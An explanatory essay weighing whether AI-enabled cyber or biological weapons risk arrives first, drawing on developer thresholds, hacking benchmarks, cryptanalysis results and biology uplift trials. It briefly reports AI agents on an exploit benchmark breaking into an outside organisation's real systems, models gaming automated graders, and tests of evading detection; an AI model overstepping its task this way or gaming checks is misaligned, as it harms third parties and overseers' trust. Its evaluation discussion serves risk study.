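# Which AI hazard arrives first: forecasts for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risk

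## What "arriving first" can mean

Advanced AI systems could help people cause mass harm, and AI developers, government testers and forecasters disagree about which kind of harm will become a serious risk first. The debate mostly concerns cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, its first product rated "high" for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). A little over a year later, the company placed a model at the top level of its risk scale for the first time. That model, GPT-6 Astra, received the rating for its hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Either biology or cyber can therefore be said to have come first, depending on which rating level is used. Both dates refer to OpenAI's risk ratings, not to attacks.

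A cyberattack breaks into, disrupts or damages computer systems. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins, and the worst of them spread from person to person. Chemical weapons poison the people exposed to them, but the poisoning is not contagious. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Developers often group the last three with radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material, under the label CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and this makes the hazards harder to rank. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's risk scale, puts biology and chemistry in a single category. OpenAI relies on biological tests for both because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, so chemistry gets no separate date. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a separate list of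 research topics that have no thresholds.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools and sources available to them. Its size depends on the comparison. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools of 2021. For new weapons, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A *novice* has basic technical training, such as a science degree, but no experience with weapons or the relevant laboratory work. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, defined in advance by a developer, at which stronger safeguards are called for. OpenAI's two thresholds are High, which calls for safeguards before release, and Critical, a more dangerous level that also calls for them during development. *Safety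 institutes* are government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK's AISI and the US CAISI.

In a *rule-out decision*, a developer treats a model as over a threshold because tests cannot show that the model is under it, even if no one has demonstrated the ability. OpenAI made such a decision for ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes a similar decision that May, when the company applied stronger CBRN safeguards to a model it had not yet shown to need them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) at first announced only that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but further testing led OpenAI to conclude that the model met it. The cyber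 date of 2026 is therefore firmer evidence of what a model can do than the biology date of 2025.

### Capability, access and harm

"Arriving" has at least three senses. Capability arrives when a model can do the dangerous thing in tests. Access arrives when an attacker can get such a model without effective safeguards. Harm arrives when a large-scale disaster happens. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly splits each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Access falls between the hazard and the event. Chin counts capability as a hazard because the same biological knowledge serves medical research and may never hurt anyone.

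The first domain to reach a capability threshold may not be the first to cause large-scale harm. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cyber only in February 2026. But someone with a capable model still has to do laboratory work to make a biological weapon, whereas a hacker may be able to use the model's output the same day. The first large-scale harm could therefore well come from cyber.

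The gap between capability and access is partly due to company policy. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards two days after designating it Critical (*Safety overview*, 2026), but at first reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. In November 2026 it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model with a trusted-access programme for defenders. OpenAI reports that when its testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

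An attacker might also steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or use a model from a less careful company. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The date an attacker gains access therefore depends on the least protected model that is capable enough, which may not be the first capable one.

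It can be hard to decide whether AI caused a particular harm. Criminals were attacking computer networks long before language models existed, so a costly attack by hackers who used a chatbot would be weak evidence that AI caused the damage. OpenAI deals with this by tracking only "net new" risks, meaning that nobody could have produced the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. California's law on advanced AI, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Both tests are sensible but will be hard to apply to cyber, where the background rate of attacks is high.

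### The slowest input

A model that knows everything about a weapon does not put the weapon in anyone's hands. The attacker needs knowledge of what to make and how. They also need hands-on skill, much of it *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and which written instructions do not fully convey. They need materials and equipment, and a way to deliver the result to its target. If any one of these is missing there is no usable weapon, so the last to arrive sets the date:

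T = max(T_knowledge, T_skill, T_materials, T_delivery)

T is the earliest date a particular attacker could have a usable weapon, and each date on the right is the earliest that attacker could obtain that input. The table gives invented dates for two weapons, A and B, before and after the arrival of an AI system that supplies only knowledge.

| Input | A, without AI | A, with AI | B, without AI | B, with AI |
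|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2036 | 2027 | 2036 | 2027 |
| Skill | 2029 | 2029 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Materials | 2027 | 2027 | 2041 | 2041 |
| Delivery | 2028 | 2028 | 2033 | 2033 |
| **Weapon possible (T)** | **2036** | **2029** | **2041** | **2041** |

The AI system brings knowledge forward by nine years in both cases, so a test of what the model knows would give both weapons the same score. Weapon A arrives seven years sooner, at which point skill becomes the obstacle and even better explanations would not save the attacker any more time. Weapon B arrives no sooner, because its attacker is waiting for materials. When knowledge is the slowest input, the time saved is the years by which AI speeds up knowledge or the years by which knowledge lagged behind the next slowest input, whichever is smaller. Otherwise, the time saved is zero.

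Nuclear weapons look like weapon B. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists fissile material and specialised equipment among the physical barriers to building one, in addition to the classified expertise required. New chemical and biological weapons look more like weapon A, if Anthropic is right that scarce human expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing them. The materials for a cyberattack are mostly computers and a network connection, which also delivers the attack. The attacker still needs knowledge and skill, and a model that can operate a computer may supply both.

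The formula is a simplification that fails in some predictable ways. Inputs can substitute for one another. An attacker with money can hire the skill they lack, and a cleverer design may need less material or practice. Where several routes lead to the same weapon, each route is ready when its slowest input is, and the weapon arrives when the first route is ready. The inputs also depend on each other. If nobody can start practising until they have the instructions, then getting the instructions earlier brings skill forward too, and AI saves more time than the table shows.

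AI may help with more than knowledge. OpenAI includes "assistance with laboratory work" in its biological and chemical category, and one version of its Critical threshold describes a model that, once connected to equipment, makes a biological threat without human intervention. Such a model would supply the skill as well as the knowledge. In the invented example, if AI brought weapon A's skill date forward to 2027, the weapon would arrive in 2028, because delivery would then be the last obstacle.

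The answer also depends on the attacker. Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds and another for a well-resourced team, which it imagines as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The novice may lack every input, while the team may lack only a rare specialist. A model that could replace that specialist could help the team a great deal without helping the novice at all. T marks only when a weapon becomes possible. The formula doesn't cover whether anyone then wants to use it or whether defenders stop them.

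### How severe an event must be

People who agree on all of this can still rank the domains differently if they have different disasters in mind. OpenAI calls harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), an MIT-linked survey of 272 AI experts, gave more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind events comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions, or worse.

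Each of the first two definitions can be met by either a number of casualties or a sum of money, but they imply very different amounts per casualty. One pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. If "thousands" begins at 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, OpenAI's definition implies $100 million per casualty, a thousand times as much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors on their scale may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have focused on financial harm because it is easier to quantify.

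Suppose a cyberattack freezes payments and shipping for weeks, costs $150 billion and kills almost nobody. The next year, somebody releases a known pathogen, and health authorities contain it after 5,000 deaths and $30 billion in losses. Only the cyberattack matches the survey's examples, so by that standard the cyber hazard arrived first. The biological hazard arrived first under OpenAI's definition, because the outbreak meets it and the cyberattack does not.

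Judging by deaths generally favours biology, because an infection that spreads can kill far more people than the attacker reaches directly, while most of the damage from cyberattacks is economic. Judging by financial losses favours cyber, because it includes cyberattacks that would never qualify on deaths, though it does not exclude biology, since a large epidemic is also enormously expensive. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 favours biology, since a chemical attack cannot spread by contagion and would have great difficulty reaching that scale.

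A lower threshold makes chemical weapons a plausible candidate again. The California law sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. A poison attack that killed 80 people would count under this law but under none of the other definitions. According to AGORA, this part of the law also covers a model's expert-level help to a person making a CBRN weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A cyberattack in which a human hacker closely directs the model could therefore do more than $1 billion of damage without meeting the definition.

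The words "single incident" matter most for cyber. A thousand separate extortion attacks at $300 million each would meet OpenAI's definition if their damage were counted together, at $300 billion, but none would reach even California's $1 billion threshold. OpenAI describes the danger at its High cyber threshold as this kind of cumulative harm, from a growing volume of existing kinds of attack. Such harm could build up for years without a clear date of arrival.

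## The case for cyber first

One reason to rank cyber first is that hackers, like AI models, work almost entirely in software. A model can write attack code, run it, check whether it worked and try again. Because a computer can also check the results, developers can train models by trial and error on enormous numbers of these tasks at low cost. Ordinary programming skill is also useful for attacks, and an attacker needs no laboratory or controlled materials. Criminals and states already attack networks every day, so a capable model would reach people who know how to use it in attacks.

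People who make this argument expect the danger soon. In June 2026, agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned, "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter describing "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security tools. Both warnings cover only cyber, so they are better evidence that the danger is close than that it will arrive before the other hazards. The argument that cyber comes first depends more on how models learn.

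### Practice that a computer can check

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make steps that led to high scores more likely. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct solution, as long as the program or person can recognise one. According to OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this kind of training teaches models to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes".

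A *verifiable task* is one whose success a computer can check quickly and cheaply. Many hacking tasks are verifiable. A developer can hide a random string of characters where only a successful intruder could read it, then have a model attack the machine. If the model returns the string, the attack worked. The check takes a fraction of a second and needs no expert.

Speed matters because most attempts at a hard task fail. If a model succeeds with probability p, a developer needs about k/p attempts to collect k successes for the model to learn from. At a success rate of one in a thousand, collecting 100 successes takes about 100,000 attempts. If each attempt takes a minute, 100 machines running in parallel would finish in about 17 hours. Biological experiments can take much longer. One of OpenAI's tests draws on a study that followed the evolution of bacterial viruses for 30 days, and at 30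 days per attempt, 100 laboratories would need about 82 years to make the same number of attempts.

Laboratory feedback isn't always that slow. A single experiment can measure thousands of variants at once, and another of OpenAI's biology tests gives the model 5,000 such measurements to work from. But someone still has to buy the supplies and do the work properly, and when an experiment fails, the cause may be a bad idea or poor lab technique. A developer could replace the experiment with a computer program that predicts the result. OpenAI used to score DNA designs this way but retired the test, expecting that it would become hard to tell a model that had improved at biology from one that had learned to copy the predictor's mistakes. Training a model against a predictor would have the same problem.

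Astra's results fit the argument. On a fresh set of browser flaws it scored 39.0%, up from 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly, its score was almost unchanged, at 0.528 compared with 0.529. It improved from 0.30 to 0.40 at predicting how mutations change a human protein, but OpenAI's provisional threshold for Critical ability on that test is 0.60. The contrast is only suggestive, because the scales aren't comparable and AI companies have commercial reasons to put more effort into code than into biology.

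There is better evidence that coding skill carries over to hacking. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its hacking ability to general gains in capability. Opus 5 nevertheless did better on cyber tests than Opus 4.8, an earlier model. If that is typical, a company that makes its models better at programming will also make them better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to. However, while Opus 5 improved at finding flaws, it remained well behind Mythos 5, Anthropic's specialist-access model, at turning them into attacks.

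Automatic checks can also go wrong. A model may earn the score through a shortcut without doing the task. In one of OpenAI's tests, the public grading program did not reliably detect whether the model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second AI agent to audit the answers. Even cyber tasks are therefore verifiable only to a degree, but fixing a grading program takes much less work than repeating a month of laboratory experiments.

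### Turning known flaws into attacks

An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner did not intend, such as run an intruder's commands. Most hacking benchmarks give the model a known flaw and ask for an exploit. The table shows the results reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for the two models, which were tested without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

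| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent flaws in the same component | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in many kinds of software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |

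The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative number here, and OpenAI itself says it may be inflated. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit flaws in V8, the component of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. The model is given a description of each flaw along with the fix, has five attempts, and can earn partial credit. Many of the flaws are also old enough to have appeared in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded by using a different one it recalled.

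That is why OpenAI built the fresh version, using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scores much lower on it, though part of the drop may be due to stricter scoring, since OpenAI discusses the fresh test in terms of how often the model gains full control. The comparison between models is more useful. Astra scored seven times as high as a model OpenAI had released only a few months earlier, on flaws neither could have memorised. During the test, Astra also found two flaws nobody had told it about and used them in its attacks.

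ExploitGym has a broader set of targets (ordinary applications, V8 and the Linux kernel) and stricter grading, with no credit for partial progress. To pass, the model must retrieve a secret string from the target, and a second AI system must confirm that the model exploited the intended flaw. Astra failed more than half of the challenges. Fable 5.1, the best Claude model in OpenAI's table, scored 30.4%, about the same as Sol.

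SRE-Bench tests a skill that attackers need when a vendor keeps its source code private. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts. Memorisation is unlikely because the 19 underlying programs have never been public.

Anthropic's models followed a similar path a few months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to selected defenders, solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the model's system card. Those challenges can therefore no longer measure progress. On harder tests of exploit development, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests.

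The leading companies' models have similar scores on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws from descriptions. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had adapted for security work scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The ability is therefore unlikely to depend on one company's secret method.

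All of these benchmarks leave out most of what a real attack involves beyond the exploit. No defenders are watching for the intruder, the model doesn't have to choose a target, and in most of the tests somebody has already found the flaw.

### Whole networks and longer tasks

The UK's AISI tests whether models can carry out longer attacks. Its *cyber ranges* are simulated networks in which the attacker must move from machine to machine towards a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

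In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed Cooling Tower, and AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, before reaching the industrial equipment. The later success therefore came from more work on the same model, without a new release. But Mythos 5 did not complete Cooling Tower, so performance on this range is still inconsistent.

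These networks are small, and the attacker starts inside them. The systems record alerts, but nobody responds. AISI has since built a range called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections. No model had completed it when Anthropic (2026) published AISI's findings in the Mythos 5 system card, though the best runs reached step 21 of 23.

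AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It estimates how long a human expert would take over each task in a set of short, self-contained hacking problems. It then works out the length at which a given model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes. If this length doubles every d months, then after t months it is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

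where L₀ is the length at the start. In November 2025 AISI put d at 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Over a year the first rate would turn 16 minutes into 45, and the second would turn it into 94. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate predicted. AISI says it cannot yet tell whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

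The exact figure is uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how long a task must be before such a model begins to fail. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what an attacker could get by letting the same model process more. However, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is dropped from the data.

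Other measurements give similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, used ten professional security experts as its human baseline and found that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Results on general software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. If hacking ability comes largely from coding ability, we would expect the cyber and software rates to be similar.

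The improvement is easier to see over a longer period, without fitting a curve. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that had risen to 50% by the time of the report, and in 2025 a model first completed a task that normally requires ten years of experience. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was passing 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

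Dangerous cyber capabilities may become widely available soon after they appear in the best closed models. On AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. A company can block dangerous requests to a model it hosts, but not to one that people have downloaded.

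### Codebreaking

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and software updates, and attempts to break it are often verifiable too. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of *factoring*, which here means finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together to make a public key. Finding them can take years of computing, but one multiplication is enough to check the answer.

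On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. His web page, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), gives little more than the number and its two factors, which are enough to confirm the result. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu had set the previous record only 16 days earlier, on September 3, by factoring the 862-bit RSA-260.

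Claude did not discover a new way to factor numbers. It adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and the job then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. (A GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year.) With the standard method for numbers of this size, the work needed to factor N grows roughly as

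exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key, which some old systems still use, would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. That is about 900 GPU-years, which an organisation with a large data centre could manage. A 2,048-bit key, the common modern size, would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also says that ordinary computers can't break 2,048-bit keys. The record is good evidence that AI makes skilled engineering easier, but not that AI can break the encryption most people rely on.

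Other results involved new mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack by Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that experts had reviewed for two years in a US government competition. The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Mythos Preview found, developed and checked it in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. No real system uses HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to break.

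The same model improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for protecting stored and transmitted data. The attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it is still far from practical. It is interesting mainly because the model found it in a week, while two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right.

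In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green distinguishes the HAWK attack, which can run on a computer, from the AES attack, which cannot. For an attack that runs in a few hours, "verification is extremely easy", because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. For a subtle speed-up to an attack that nobody could carry out, people may have to check the reasoning. Even a computer-checked proof helps only if a person has stated the theorem correctly. The verifiability argument is therefore strongest for attacks that an attacker could use, which are also the ones that could cause harm.

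On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, fixing a single program would not solve the problem. The remedy is to move to newer *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and are unaffected by the findings. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods, so the cost of an attack is not publicly known. But they have moved up the change in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that suggests they take the weaknesses seriously.

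### Hardened targets

Even if these scores are accurate, cyber may not come first, because exercises are easier than real targets. Companies that make browsers and operating systems employ security teams and add layers of protection, so one flaw is rarely enough for an attacker. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns *hardened* software of this kind.

The best evidence that models' hacking skills extend beyond test exercises is that they have found many *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, in software that millions use. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious ones in open-source code that automated tools had already searched for millions of processor-hours. It also reports that in January 2026 the security company AISLE discovered all 12 of the flaws fixed in a release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much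 of the internet's traffic. Some had been there since 1998, missed by decades of human review.

An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a working attack, so OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system from start to finish. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once and had its targets' source code. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

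An outside test by the security company Irregular had less dramatic results. It consisted of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found a zero-day in the latest release of a widely deployed database system and used it to run its own code on the server. It also succeeded against a browser component, but with a major layer of the browser's protection switched off. It solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

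The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI describes successes on two products, with ample computing power and access to source code. This proves that such attacks are possible but is little evidence of how often they would work. Irregular's test measures the success rate across many targets, and that rate falls to zero for the hardest ones. I would rely more on Irregular's result to judge how exposed a typical well-defended system is, and more on OpenAI's to judge what a rich and patient attacker could do.

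The models are weaker at stealth. In Irregular's smaller exercises, Astra's success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for Sol, but its success rate in evading detection was 52%, against Sol's 51%. Training may improve stealth less because it is easier to test whether an intruder got in than to reproduce how an alert security team would respond. But attacks can sometimes succeed without stealth. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents that were supposed to be working on ExploitGym broke into an outside organisation's real systems.

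Many potential victims do not have hardened systems. AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real organisations, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and it judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once inside. The objection about hardened targets is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon bring down a major bank, but it applies much less to a small hospital with old computers and nobody watching the alerts.

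## The case for biology first

People who expect biology to become dangerous first argue that would-be biological attackers mainly lack expertise, which language models are best at supplying. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. If a model can supply the missing expertise, many more people could try. This argument is compatible with AI learning to hack faster than it learns laboratory work.

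Contagion also means that one success could be enough, whereas a criminal who breaks into one hospital's computers usually has to do more work to get into the next. Suppose that N groups each make one attempt, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In an example with invented numbers, each group that tries has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 1% with ten groups and 63% with 1,000. AI could therefore raise the danger a great deal by letting more people try, even if nearly all of them still failed. But the newcomers would probably be less capable than the groups that could already try. If each newcomer had a 0.001% chance of success, a thousand of them would add about as much risk as the original ten groups. The argument depends heavily on how much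 AI helps people with little skill, and researchers have been running trials to find out.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an early version of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts. Some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated to the systems expected "in 2-3 years" and saw a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers added safeguards. He was also concerned about cyber, chemical and nuclear misuse, but "especially biology".

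The time frame came from the growth of three inputs. Companies were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. This growth is a good reason to expect much better models, but we can't tell from it which of the missing pieces they will be able to supply.

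The forecast pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. By July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted precautionary biological classifications. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was treating Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, its label for AI that can significantly help novices to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company thought the model could save even experts substantial time, but found it difficult to say with full confidence whether it had crossed the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model can replace the rare specialists needed for new weapons, because it was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

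Amodei was therefore about right on when companies would start to treat the risk as real. But no public test has shown a model supplying all the missing pieces, and Anthropic's later classification doesn't independently confirm the forecast, because Anthropic made both. The absence of an AI-assisted epidemic doesn't count against the forecast, which was about what models could do without safeguards.

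Evidence of actual misuse is harder to interpret. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in support of biological weapons between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence "not of the imminence" of biological threats, but of research linked to states whose scientists routinely get round its access controls. People doing that kind of work already have training, so we can learn little about novices from these cases.

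### What an expert supplies

A model can offer textbook knowledge, such as how a virus copies itself or what a published method involves. It can help plan an experiment by choosing a method, putting the steps in order and listing the supplies they need. It can also help troubleshoot by working out why an experiment failed and what to change.

People who expect biological risk to arrive first tend to see troubleshooting as the main obstacle, more than knowledge or planning. Textbook knowledge was available before language models, so a model that provides it mostly saves time. Planning is harder, but a planner can take much from published work. When an experiment fails, several different mistakes could explain the result, and published methods seldom list everything that can go wrong, so a beginner without an experienced colleague can get stuck.

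Learning to spot mistakes could greatly improve a beginner's chance of completing a procedure. Suppose the procedure has ten steps and the beginner gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If the beginner can tell when a step has failed and repeat it once, the success rate rises to 96% for each step and 66% for the whole procedure, even if their technique hasn't improved.

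Much of an expert's skill at troubleshooting is tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes several forms of it. Some is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. Some is bodily skill, such as the muscle memory needed to handle samples without contaminating them. Some is spread across a team whose members each know a part. A chatbot should help most with the judgement that experts could write down, and least with bodily skill.

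Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each kind of laboratory skill.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
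| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so talk of a single tacit-knowledge "barrier" makes misuse look harder than it is. They cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who enter a competition to engineer living systems. But most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker would not have. The times in the table are also estimates by SecureBio's own scientists, and nobody has measured them in a trial.

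### Written tests

The first controlled trials found little uplift. In a 2024 RAND study, teams with language models did not write significantly better plans for a biological attack than teams with only the internet. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift either, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models tested were much weaker than today's.

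The result was very different on the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, where OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties (METR, 2026). The experts averaged about 22%. Model scores have risen from about 30% for a 2024 model to about 52% for the best model in 2026 (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

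The experts scored low partly because of how the test is graded. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a respondent must identify every true one to get any credit. Someone with an independent 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would get a seven-statement question right only 21% of the time. On the same assumptions, a score of 52% requires 91% accuracy on each statement. The models' advantage is real, but an expert who scores 22% may still be right about most practical matters.

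The test also leaves out part of the troubleshooting, because somebody who understands the experiment has already described what went wrong and chosen which details to include. A novice has to notice the problem first, and may not know which details matter. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw data for a related reason. Everyday laboratory work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which a benchmark built from the figures in scientific papers may not include.

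*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the models' ability novices could use. The study gave 57 people eight sets of computer-based or written biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, novices with only the internet scored about 5%, and those who also had language models scored over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is the ratio of the odds. The ratio of the scores is about 3.5, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which was better than the experts.

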